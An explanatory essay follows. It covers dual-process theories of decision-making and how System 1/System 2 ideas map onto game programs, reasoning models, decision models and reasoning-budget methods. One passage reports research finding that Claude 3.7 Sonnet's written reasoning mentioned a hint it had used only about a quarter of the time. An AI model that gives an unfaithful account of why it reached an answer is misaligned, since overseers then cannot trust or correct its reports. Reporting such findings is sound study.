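Other researchers have tried to explain why a brain would have two ways of deciding. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) compares two ways of estimating how good an action is. Planning, which the paper calls tree search, works through the action's likely consequences step by step. Habit relies on a single stored value for the action, based on how well it has turned out before. This value is easy to look up but contains no record of what the reward was.

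Psychologists can tell the two apart by making a reward less attractive. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then feed it pellets until it has had enough, or pair the pellets with illness, and let it press the lever again without giving it any food. Rats press much less if their training was moderate, but after long training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the pellets.

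However, rats trained for a long time still respond to the change if they have learned two actions for two different foods. They also seem to keep planning the last step, going to the tray, though Daw and colleagues consider this evidence weaker. Brain damage also affects which of the two ways of deciding rats use. Rats whose dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, has lost its supply of dopamine remain sensitive to the food's value however long they train. Rats with damage to certain parts of the prefrontal cortex behave habitually even after moderate training.

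Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_{\text{tree}}(s,a) & \text{if } \sigma^2_{\text{tree}} < \sigma^2_{\text{cache}} \\ \bar{Q}_{\text{cache}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action *a* in situation *s*, the bars mark average estimates, and each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimate from planning ("tree") or from stored values ("cache"). Planning makes better use of scarce experience, because anything the rat learns about one step immediately affects its estimates for all the others. But each step of looking ahead adds some error. Stored values avoid this error but need more experience to become accurate.

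Suppose that, after a rat's long training, uncertainty about the task adds 0.004 to the variance of planning, each step of looking ahead adds another 0.004, and stored values have a variance of 0.010. Going to the tray takes one step of planning, giving a variance of 0.008, so the rat plans. Pressing the lever takes two steps, giving a variance of 0.012, so the rat relies on habit. If the rat had to learn about two levers and two foods, it would have less experience of each, and its stored values might never become reliable enough for it to act from habit.

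In simulations, Daw and colleagues reproduced all these effects of training. They simplified the tasks, aimed to match the general pattern rather than the exact numbers, and assumed the error in planning rather than measuring it. But their theory makes testable predictions. For example, a mentally demanding task should push animals towards habit, and unexpected changes in how rewards work should favour planning.

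Daw and colleagues' model has no satisficer. Habit and planning both estimate the probability that an action will eventually bring a valued reward, and the higher the estimate, the more likely the rat is to choose that action, whichever system the estimate comes from. Daw and colleagues contrast this with theories in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. In their model, habit and planning serve the same ends, and habit sometimes serves them better than planning does.

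Their rule counts the errors of planning but not the time it takes, although Kool et al. (2018) point out that planning always takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) accounts for this time. In its model, an animal plans only if it expects a better estimate to be worth more than the rewards it could have earned in the meantime. The paper introduces the idea through Simon's satisficer, but its rule is again based on the value of computation, and the animal needs no aspiration level.

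### Why two systems?

Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many systems of thinking it would be best for a mind to have. With more systems, an agent can match its effort more closely to the problem, but it has to spend more effort deciding which system to use.

A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose a person faces small, medium and large decisions equally often, and a mistake costs her 2, 50 or 98 points. She has an even chance of a mistake if she doesn't think at all. After *n* minutes of thought, the chance falls to 1/(2(*n* + 1)), but each minute also costs her a point. With one system, she should think for four minutes about everything. With two, she should decide small matters at once and give the others five minutes. With three, she should take zero, four and six minutes. Her average loss then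 depends on how much it costs her to choose between systems:

| Number of systems | Loss if each extra system costs 0.05 | Loss if it costs 0.5 | Loss if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.00 | 9.00 | **9.00** |
| Two | 7.83 | **8.28** | 9.78 |
| Three | **7.77** | 8.67 | 11.67 |

If all her decisions were alike, one system would be best however cheap the choice was.

Milli and colleagues studied single choices between two options and plans with several uncertain steps. In both cases, the best number of decision-making systems depended on how varied the problems were and how much effort it took to choose between systems. When two were best, one was fast and prone to error and the other was slow and accurate. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021), they reported that, under a plausible range of conditions, the best pair is a fast system that does not deliberate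 at all and a slow one that does.

Their result explains why a well-designed mind might have two systems, but it does not show whether the human mind does. Nor does it support the idea that one system satisfices and the other maximises. In the example, the person chooses both amounts of thinking to keep her average loss as low as possible. Even her slow system stops after five minutes, although another minute would make a mistake less likely.

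### A model in which System 2 does maximise

Masatlioglu and Vu combine deliberate and intuitive choice in one formula, with System 2 as a maximiser. They chose this assumption for simplicity and relax it later in their paper. Their System 1 is not a satisficer. Its choices are partly random, and it neither has an aspiration level nor searches until an option meets one.

The assumption makes it possible to work out from choices alone how often a person deliberates. Suppose a renter likes flat A best, then B, then C. When all three are available, her deliberate choices all go to A, so any choice of B or C must be intuitive. If she picks B and C equally often, they have the same intuitive appeal. Now A is let to someone else, and she chooses B over C 70 per cent of the time. Intuition alone would give B half her choices, so if *α* is her chance of deliberating,

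$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 0.7$$

and *α* is 0.4. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from sets of two and three options are always enough to recover *α*, the person's ranking and the relative appeal of each option. If she sometimes stopped deliberating at the first acceptable flat, B might owe some of its choices to deliberation even when A was available, and this calculation would fail.

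The model also handles a well-known problem about buses better than the standard model, which consists of the intuitive part alone. Suppose a commuter prefers her car to a red bus, finds them equally appealing at a glance and deliberates 40 per cent of the time. She drives on 70 per cent of days. If the company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, she should have little reason to drive less. The standard model, fitted to the original 70 per cent, predicts that she will now drive on 54 per cent of days, while Masatlioglu and Vu's formula gives 60 per cent. As the company adds more such buses, her driving approaches zero in the standard model but never falls below 40 per cent in theirs.

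Masatlioglu and Vu offer another interpretation of the formula, in which System 1 acts first and keeps the effort of choosing low, and System 2 intervenes when the result is unsatisfactory. This introduces something like an aspiration level, but System 2 applies it, to decide how far to improve on what System 1 would have done.

The basic model leaves out the work of searching. In it, a person who deliberates finds the best of forty options as reliably as the best of two, but the New York students usually missed the best of forty hard sums, even with unlimited time. Masatlioglu and Vu consider an extension in which *α* falls as the number of options grows. But a lower *α* could then mean either that people deliberate less often or that they deliberate just as often and stop sooner.

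The difference matters for one of their applications, the order in which an online shop should list its products. They assume that intuitive shoppers favour products near the top, while deliberate shoppers search the whole list for the best one. If deliberate shoppers instead read down the list and buy the first product that is good enough, the shop can influence them too by changing the order.

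## Do AI systems have a System 1 and a System 2?

Engineers use the labels "System 1" and "System 2" for parts of game programs, language models and robots. In 2026, companies began selling small "System 1 models" that only choose between options. Game programs have a fast part and a slow part, but in language models the two "systems" are usually two ways of running a single network.

### Game programs that learn from their own search

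In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its fast part is a neural network. In one pass over a position, the network gives every legal move a probability, *P*, and estimates who will win. The slow part is a tree search, which follows possible lines of play and uses the network to assess each new position it reaches. At every branch, the search takes the move with the highest value of

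$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average assessment of the lines that began with move *a* in position *s*, *N(s,a)* is the number of times the search has tried that move, *N(s)* is the total number of tries across all moves, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore starts with the moves that the network favours, drops those that turn out badly, and occasionally tries a neglected one.

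After 1,600 such runs the program makes its move, and the results of the search become training material for the network. Suppose the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, but the search tried them 400, 1,120 and 80 times because the lines beginning with B kept turning out well. Those tries are 25, 70 and 5 per cent of the total. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these shares, and its estimate *v* of the result towards the actual result *z* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), by reducing

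$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln P(s,a)$$

where $\pi_a$ is move *a*'s share of the tries. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's weights small.) The next time a similar position comes up, the network will favour B from the start, and the search can look for something better still.

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published a similar method for the game of Hex in the same year, and compared the network to intuition and the search to deliberation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) describes human learning in much the same way, with System 2's solutions becoming examples that System 1 can later use with little effort. Simon's phrase "analyses frozen into habit" would describe the trained network well.

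AlphaGo Zero's network alone reached 3,055 on its developers' rating scale, close to the rating of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, it reached 5,185. But a fast network can also play very well without search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on ten million chess games scored by a search program, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating in online blitz against people.

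The search also works differently from Kahneman's System 2, which becomes active when a quick answer looks doubtful. AlphaGo Zero searches before every move. Each slow search runs the fast network hundreds of times and could not work without it.

### Language models that write out their steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and runs through a fixed number of layers of computation for each. If it has to answer 17 × 24 immediately, it has only those layers to do the calculation. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can read both numbers back and add them. The text then serves partly as working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define System 2. Developers train reasoning models to write out such steps before they answer.

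Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Decision Models*, compared direct answers with answers after reasoning from the same 27-billion-parameter network. On one set of rule-based decisions, the network got 89.1 per cent right when it answered directly, and 96.9 per cent when it reasoned four times and gave the majority answer. Reasoning helped most with exact calculations involving dates and numbers, on which three networks got 56 to 66 per cent right when they answered directly and 98 to 100 per cent after reasoning. Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

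They also used reasoning to train a network to answer directly. A reasoning model answered each practice question four times. If it chose B three times and A once, they trained the network to give B a probability of 75 per cent without reasoning first. Together with more varied practice questions, this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on one test and 1.5 on another, but by only 0.8 on each against a more carefully chosen baseline. As in AlphaGo Zero, a slow process trained a fast one, but here the slow process did not improve along with the fast one, so the gains could not build on one another.

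Nothing in such a network marks a boundary between two kinds of thinking. Users can often set how much a model reasons, from not at all to a lot, and a little reasoning can produce less accurate answers than none. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with limits from 128 to 2,048 reasoning tokens. At the lowest limit, one model's accuracy fell from 69.7 to 56.3 per cent, while higher limits improved the accuracy of all four.

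### Robots with a fast controller

In 2025 the company Figure described Helix, which controls a humanoid robot with two networks that the company calls System 1 and System 2. System 2, which has seven billion parameters, takes in camera images and an instruction. Seven to nine times a second, it sends System 1 a compressed summary of what the robot should do. System 1, which has 80 million parameters, uses the latest summary and new images to update the robot's movements 200 times a second. The robot can therefore correct its grip without waiting for System 2 to interpret the instruction again.

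"System 2" is slow here only compared with the controller. It doesn't write out steps or compare plans, and it finishes far sooner than the three seconds Bago and De Neys allowed for an intuitive answer. A design for operating phones is closer to Kahneman's division of work. According to *Bongard* (2026), a researcher named Zhang paired a planning model with a fast one that carries out individual actions on the screen. This saved time and money but slightly lowered the success rate.

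### Models that only choose

Zhang's fast model was Jev, a commercial "System One" model from the company TypeSafe AI. The user supplies a description of the situation, a question and a list of possible answers. Jev runs once, writes nothing and returns a probability for each answer. Developers can make a similar decision model from an ordinary language model by labelling the options A, B and C and reading the score, *z*, that it gives each letter as the next token. They convert the scores into probabilities with

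$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A community index already lists more than 170 decision models, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues asked decision models and language models the same 78,362 questions. Typical questions were whether a message is a phishing attempt or whether a patch fixes a bug.

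| Model | How it answers | Accuracy | Time per request | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasons briefly, then writes probabilities | 81.1% | 2.29 s | $10.38 |
| Jev | One pass, no text | 72.6% | 0.32 s | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Writes probabilities without reasoning | 71.2% | 1.28 s | $0.14 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | One pass, no text | 68.6% | 0.14 s | $0.11 |

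The last two rows describe the same network, because OpenAI's Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) counts models that write text as System 2, which would make Luna both a System 1 and a System 2. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) treats any language model as System 1-like when its reasoning is off, so by that definition Luna would be a System 1 in both rows.

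A decision model scores every option on the list, and the software around it normally picks the one with the highest probability, so the model is not a satisficer.

A model that makes good single decisions can still fail at a longer task. Jev and two other models in *System1-Arena* each chose the right next step 67.8 per cent of the time, but Jev completed 17.4 per cent of whole tasks, while the other two completed 26.5 and 5.7 per cent. This may be because a wrong step changes every situation that follows. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) also reports that accuracy on separate decisions about images, video and audio does not predict progress in a continuing task. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues had Jev play FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid with holes in the ice. Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get round a hole.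 An open language model that answered without reasoning made the same mistake.

### Reasoning tests made for people

In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave language models new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test questions, including the bat-and-ball problem. Up to GPT-3, models made more of the typical human mistakes as they grew larger and more fluent. The ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, often after writing out their steps, as if System 2 had begun to correct System 1. They were still accurate when the researchers stopped them from writing out steps, so their quick answers had improved too, much as many of Bago and De Neys's participants were right at the first attempt.

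A model may also get a question right because it met the answer in training. Halimeh and colleagues tried to allow for this in a letter-counting test, which they gave to six models from 2025 and 2026. Each model answered five questions 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it set to high. Overall accuracy rose from 80.3 to 99.3 per cent. Some of the words were invented, so that no model could have memorised the answers:

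| Question | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| r in "raspberry" | 81.8% | 100% |
| w in "waspbewwy" | 53.0% | 96.8% |
| w in "raspberry" | 100% | 100% |
| s in "laspbelly" | 77.8% | 100% |
| b in "baspbebbby" | 89.0% | 99.8% |

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most with the invented words. That is true on average, but mainly because of "waspbewwy". Reasoning helped more with counting the r's in "raspberry" than the b's in the invented "baspbebbby". The test is good evidence that reasoning improves counting, but it doesn't show how much the quick answers depend on memory.

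Jev's results raise the same doubt. A System 1 should be weak at calculation, but Deußer and colleagues found that Jev did better on the calculation-heavy questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, than on the rest, while the two open models they tested did not. Their checks ruled out shallow memorisation, but Jev may still have learned particular questions and their answers.

### Defaults and customer ratings

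In their main experiment, Halimeh and colleagues tested whether two common ways of influencing shoppers also work on AI agents that operate a web browser. They ran 3,600 agents on the same six models, again with reasoning either off or high. Each agent visited a simulated grocery shop and bought one of two products in each of six categories. One version of the shop had one of the two products already selected, another labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction, and a third did neither. The researchers varied which product they favoured, so agents would pick the favoured product half the time if the methods had no effect.

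They classed the default as an influence on automatic thinking, since keeping it takes no thought, and the label as an influence on reflective thinking, since it works only if the agent takes in what it says. They expected reasoning to weaken the first and strengthen the second, and on average it did. The estimated share of choices that kept the default fell from 92 to 86 per cent, and the share that followed the label rose from 96 to 98 per cent. The models differed a great deal, however (some of these estimates are calculated from the published coefficients):

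| Model | Default, reasoning off | Default, high reasoning | Label, reasoning off | Label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Most of the fall in the first two columns comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. With high reasoning, the default no longer had any noticeable effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the two Claude models kept the default almost as often as before. The label was already so effective with reasoning off that its effect could hardly increase.

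In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) then tested three decision models on a shopping task, with 600 runs each. Without a default or a label, the models chose the favoured product 47 to 49 per cent of the time. Jev kept the default in 99.9 per cent of choices and followed the label in 82 per cent. The figures were 97.5 and 75 per cent for Microsoft's Decision-1, and 99.4 and 96 per cent for Liquid AI's d1. All three were more susceptible to the default than to the label, and Kaltenpoth and colleagues see this as the pattern that dual-process theory predicts for System 1.

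If so, language models should show the same pattern when their reasoning is off. But four of the six in the table followed the label more often than they kept the default. Kaltenpoth and colleagues point out that the two experiments also differed slightly in their instructions and software. The default may also have worked partly by saving a click. A decision model picks its next click from those available on the page, and if the shop has already selected a product, the model can go straight to the next category.

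It is also doubtful that following the label was a mistake. The agents had to choose the product they preferred from only a picture and a short description, and high customer satisfaction is a reason to prefer a product, while being preselected is not. Reasoning may have made some agents pay more attention to relevant information, which would not require two kinds of thinking. A more telling experiment would be to ask agents to choose the cheaper product and put the label on the more expensive one.

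### Building an assistant

An engineer building an assistant to search for flats can take some good ideas from dual-process theory. She might use a fast model to sort hundreds of advertisements and a reasoning model to work out what each promising flat would cost with heating and bus fares. The fast model could also pass a question to the reasoning model whenever its two top answers are almost equally likely, much as De Neys thinks people begin to deliberate when two intuitions are about equally strong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. On their development sets, it achieved a median of 92 per cent of the improvement from reasoning about every question, with 27 to 58 per cent as much generated text.

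The theory will mislead her if she expects reasoning to make the assistant more cautious. In *System1-Arena*, up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 70.2 to 75.6 per cent, but its average confidence rose from 81.4 to 97.4 per cent. Its Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities, worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. On a question with two options, a wrong answer scores 1.28 at 80 per cent confidence and 1.88 at 97 per cent. An assistant that is meant to consult the renter whenever it is unsure may therefore do so too rarely after reasoning.

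A fast model can repeat its answers and still be unreliable. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that such models lose many more of their correct answers when the options are reordered than when the question is repeated. She should shuffle the flats and see whether the assistant still picks the same one.

The steps that a model writes out may also be a poor guide to why it chose a flat, so they may not help the engineer find out what went wrong. In the letter-counting test, Halimeh and colleagues marked only the final answers, because a model could count correctly in its written steps and then give the wrong total. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. People do this too. Wason's participants defended their choice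 of cards with reasons that had little to do with how they had chosen them.

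## How do AI systems decide how much computation to spend?

A reasoning model may write a few hundred tokens before it answers, or tens of thousands. Each token costs time, energy and money, whether or not it improves the answer. Suppose a right answer is worth *V* to the user and a wrong one nothing, the model has a probability *p(n)* of being right after *n* tokens, and each token costs *c*. The expected net value of the answer is then

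$$U(n) = V\,p(n) - c\,n$$

This is the value of computation again, applied to a whole answer instead of a single step.

In this invented example, a model is right 70 per cent of the time after 200 tokens, 80 per cent after 2,000 and 82 per cent after 20,000. Tokens cost 10 dollars per million.

| Tokens | Accuracy | Cost | Net value if a right answer is worth $0.10 | Net value if it is worth $1 | Net value if it is worth $10 |
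|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | $0.002 | **$0.068** | $0.698 | $6.998 |
| 2,000 | 80% | $0.02 | $0.060 | **$0.780** | $7.980 |
| 20,000 | 82% | $0.20 | −$0.118 | $0.620 | **$8.000** |

The middle budget is best if a right answer is worth anything from 18 cents to 9 dollars. If a right answer is worth *V* and a wrong one does harm *L*, the user should choose a budget as if a right answer were worth *V* + *L*. A renter might therefore allow 200 tokens for the question of which of two flats is nearer a park, and 20,000 for whether her lease lets the landlord double the rent.

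A satisficer could instead require an accuracy of at least 75 per cent and choose the smallest budget that reaches it, which is 2,000 tokens. She doesn't need to know *V* or *c*, but she will spend as many tokens on the park question as on the lease question. Both she and the maximiser need to know how accuracy changes with length. This is hard to find out because the relationship differs between questions, and accuracy does not always rise with length.

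### Reasoning too long and giving up too soon

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, had six open models reason through 963 mathematics, science and programming questions 16 times each. They cut off each piece of reasoning roughly every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each stopping point. On average, 64 per cent of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, and by the end accuracy had fallen 9 percentage points below that peak.

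Some of this fall is an optimiser's curse, because the researchers picked the peak after seeing the results. Suppose a model is right half the time wherever it stops, and they test 16 answers at each of 32 stopping points, about as many points as in a typical run. The best point will score about 75 per cent on average by luck alone, so accuracy will seem to fall by 25 points when it hasn't changed. Luck matters much less on questions the model nearly always gets right.

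Wasted tokens and lost accuracy don't always go together. On MATH-500, competition problems that these models mostly solve, 79 per cent of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy then fell by only 1.8 points. On graduate-level science questions, 61 per cent came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly separates "verbose" overthinking from "harmful" overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer early but ends with a wrong one. It attributes the harmful kind mainly to mistakes in logic or in reading images, and much less to arithmetic.

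Extra checking can make a model less accurate. Suppose each check corrects 10 per cent of wrong answers but spoils 5 per cent of right ones. A model that is right half the time gains 5 points and loses 2.5 on the first check. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time gains 2 points and loses 4. If they keep checking, both will end up near 10/(10 + 5), or 67 per cent. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues similarly explain curves on which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer by the accumulation of errors from step to step. They also found that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

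Models can also abandon a promising approach too early, which Wang and colleagues named "underthinking" in 2025. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, they found that wrong answers used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418 per cent more often. Hard problems may cause both the switching and the mistakes, so the switching may not be to blame, but using more tokens evidently doesn't guarantee that a model is thorough.

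### Caps and effort settings

The simplest control is a cap on the number of reasoning tokens. When the model reaches the cap, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), raising the cap from 64 to 1,024 tokens increased the accuracy on MATH-500 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 26.0 to 68.8 per cent. The gains shrank faster where the model already did well with a tight cap.

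A single cap on tokens will be too tight for some questions and too loose for others. Guan and colleagues calculated how many tokens could be saved if the model's accuracy at every stopping point were known in advance. Choosing only between full reasoning and none for each question would take 71 per cent of the usual tokens to match the accuracy of full reasoning. Setting a separate cap for each question would take 35 per cent, and setting a separate stopping point for each run would take 14 per cent.

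No real system has that knowledge, and the published methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of these limits. Luck also makes the limits look better than they are, especially the 14 per cent figure, because in that case the software bases each stopping point on only 16 answers.

Instead of a cap, many developers offer an effort setting, such as low or high, and the length of the reasoning still varies from question to question. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Four models attempted 125 tasks at every effort level, and more effort helped only some of the models. In a comparison of ten models at medium effort, the stronger models reasoned longer on hard tasks than on easy ones, while the weaker models reasoned for almost the same length on both. The stronger models did not reason more overall.

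### Training a model to ration its reasoning

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a small model to choose both whether to reason and for how long. They first had a reference model attempt each training problem several times, and recorded how often it succeeded and how many tokens it used. During training, a right answer earned one point plus a bonus for brevity:

$$\text{bonus} = \delta\, e^{-\alpha T/\tau}$$

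Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, $\tau$ is the reference model's average, and $\alpha$ is 0.9 times that model's success rate. The designer chooses $\delta$, the largest possible bonus. A right answer gets the full bonus if the model skips the reasoning, while a wrong answer gets no bonus, however short it is.

The bonus gives the model a stronger incentive to shorten its reasoning on easy problems. Suppose the reference model always solves one problem and solves another one time in ten. If the new model cuts its reasoning from the reference length to half of it, its bonus rises from 0.41$\delta$ to 0.64$\delta$ on the easy problem, but only from 0.91$\delta$ to 0.96$\delta$ on the hard one.

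After training, the model reasoned on about 20 per cent of its attempts at the easiest MATH-500 problems and over 70 per cent of those at the hardest. It always reasoned on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, but used 28 per cent fewer tokens than before training. It solved 56 per cent of the AIME problems within three attempts, up from 46 per cent.

The bonus may not explain the AIME result. DeepScaleR, a model trained on the same problems without a bonus for brevity, solved 58 per cent of the AIME problems and used even fewer tokens (8,473 on average, against 10,236 for Shim and colleagues' model). The bonus looks more useful on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems, where Shim and colleagues' model was about as accurate as DeepScaleR and used 23 per cent fewer tokens.

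In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) steer models while they reason, without changing the models themselves. They had each model solve 600 mathematics problems and recorded its internal state and how much reasoning was left at every paragraph break. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates the remaining reasoning, *d*, from the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On a new problem, the software recalculates *d* after each paragraph and lowers the scores of words that begin a fresh round of reflection, such as "wait". If such a word scores *m* points above average, the software subtracts $(1-d)\,m$ when *d* is below a threshold and $(1-d)\sqrt{m}$ when it is above. Suppose *m* is 9 and the threshold is 0.5. When little reasoning is left (*d* = 0.2), the word loses 7.2 points, which makes it over a thousand times less likely relative to other words. When a lot is left (*d* =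 0.8), it loses 0.6 points and is still more than half as likely as before.

On six mathematics tests, four models wrote 4 to 41 per cent fewer tokens, and none lost more than 0.2 points of accuracy. The estimate of *d* mattered, since one model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 50 to 33 per cent when Tu and colleagues suppressed the words by a fixed amount throughout.

However, the formula estimates how long the model will keep reasoning, even if some of that reasoning is unnecessary. If a model habitually checks a finished answer five times, *d* will stay too high during the first few checks. Tu and colleagues found that the method worked less well when they left out the examples that contain redundant reasoning.

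### Playing against a clock

In most tests, nothing changes until the model answers. But in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two video games, Snake and Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road. The game moved on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move. The effect of delay therefore depended on the state of the game, so using a hundred tokens might do no harm while the road was clear but lose the game when a car was one square away.

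The software added each new state of the game to the model's reasoning as it happened, so that the model would not plan around a car that had already moved. The clock also sped up during training. It started at 1,600 tokens per move, and every 40 training steps the interval shrank by a constant factor. To get from 1,600 tokens to 50 in 640 steps, that factor has to be

$$\left(\frac{50}{1600}\right)^{40/640} \approx 0.81$$

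When the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, the clock-trained model lost 18 per cent of its score on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on a new one. A model trained with only a cap on its reasoning lost 43 and 54 per cent, and one trained on the games without a clock lost at least 97 per cent. Speed did not affect a model that never reasoned, but even at the fastest setting that model did no better than the clock-trained one.

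Like Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, the model trained against a clock runs a program that makes good use of the time. Training found the model's program, and the model doesn't calculate whether another token is worth the delay.

### Agents that start small

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a file reader, so it spends computation on what it reads as well as on what it writes. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that re-read much of a website project before changing two lines to replace one icon. The paper proposes a method, E3, that first estimates how much of the project an edit involves, then makes the smallest edit that might work and checks it. If the check fails, E3 looks at more files instead of lowering its standard, like Simon's more persistent searcher.

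They compared four approaches on 121 simulated edits, with a cost that combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read:

| Approach | Edits completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file first | 100% | 122.9 |
| Search, read the files found and follow their links | 100% | 22.1 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 |
| Fixed routine of search, edit and test | 66.9% | 17.2 |

E3 used 85 per cent less computation than reading every file would, though Yin and Feng don't claim that any real agent reads everything. It used 16 per cent less than the best rival overall, but more on the largest edits, because it sometimes started too small and had to try again. In a live test with GPT-4o, E3 also used the least computation and was the fastest approach, with a comparable success rate.

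The method depends heavily on the check. Without the option to expand, E3 completed only 85 per cent of the simulated edits, so the other 15 per cent depended on the check. A real project's tests may miss an incomplete edit, and E3 would then stop before finishing it.

*DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) speeds up research agents, which mostly alternate between writing search queries and choosing pages to open. On one benchmark, an agent's accuracy fell from 63 to 57 per cent when its large model wrote queries without reasoning, but was 64 per cent when it chose pages without reasoning. The method therefore uses a small model to reason about each query, while the large model usually chooses pages without reasoning.

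The large model then judges whether each draft makes progress. The software accepts a draft if

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}} \geq \text{threshold}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the large model gives to the answers "yes" and "no". If the draft fails, the large model reasons about that step in full. Zhong and colleagues set the threshold so that this happened in about 20 per cent of steps. The agents worked 1.33 to 3.28 times as fast, with about the same accuracy.

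### Confidence or net value?

Some of these methods stop when an answer seems good enough, and others trade accuracy against cost. They also need different information in advance:

| Method | When it stops | What the designer or user must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or effort setting | Depends on how the user chose the level | How accuracy changes with length, and either a target or the value of a right answer |
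| Bonus for brevity | When training has made stopping pay (net value) | The right answers to the training problems, the reference model's record on them, and how much brevity is worth |
| Estimate of the reasoning left | Sooner when little seems left to do (closer to a confidence threshold) | How long the model reasoned about earlier problems |
| Training against a clock | When delay would cost more than it gains (net value) | How the game is scored and how fast it will run |
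| Smallest edit first | When an edit passes the check (threshold) | A check that catches incomplete work |
| Cheap drafts and a judge | When the judge is confident enough (threshold) | Trial tasks on which to set the threshold |

A confidence threshold can also maximise net value if the designer sets it for that purpose. Suppose a draft is good with probability *q*, a bad one causes a loss *L*, and full reasoning costs *k* and always gets the step right. Accepting the draft is better when the expected loss, $(1-q)L$, is less than *k*, which means when

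$$q > 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

If full reasoning costs 5 cents and a bad step costs 50, the agent should accept any draft that is at least 90 per cent likely to be good. This threshold is a reservation value, like the house seller's best minimum price. If a bad step costs 5 dollars, the threshold should rise to 99 per cent. Zhong and colleagues chose their threshold to preserve accuracy on trial tasks and then kept it fixed, so their agent checks a trivial question as strictly as an important one.

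A judge's stated confidence also has to match how often it is right. If only 70 per cent of the drafts that the judge rates at 90 per cent are good, the agent in this example will expect to lose at most 5 cents on each one it accepts, but it may lose up to 15.

### What a long answer costs

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of AI systems' energy use and adjusts them to count the same parts of a data centre. Its typical figures are 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for an answer with reasoning and 150 for a coding agent's task. A reasoning answer takes about 14 times as much energy as a short one, and an agent's task about 440 times as much.

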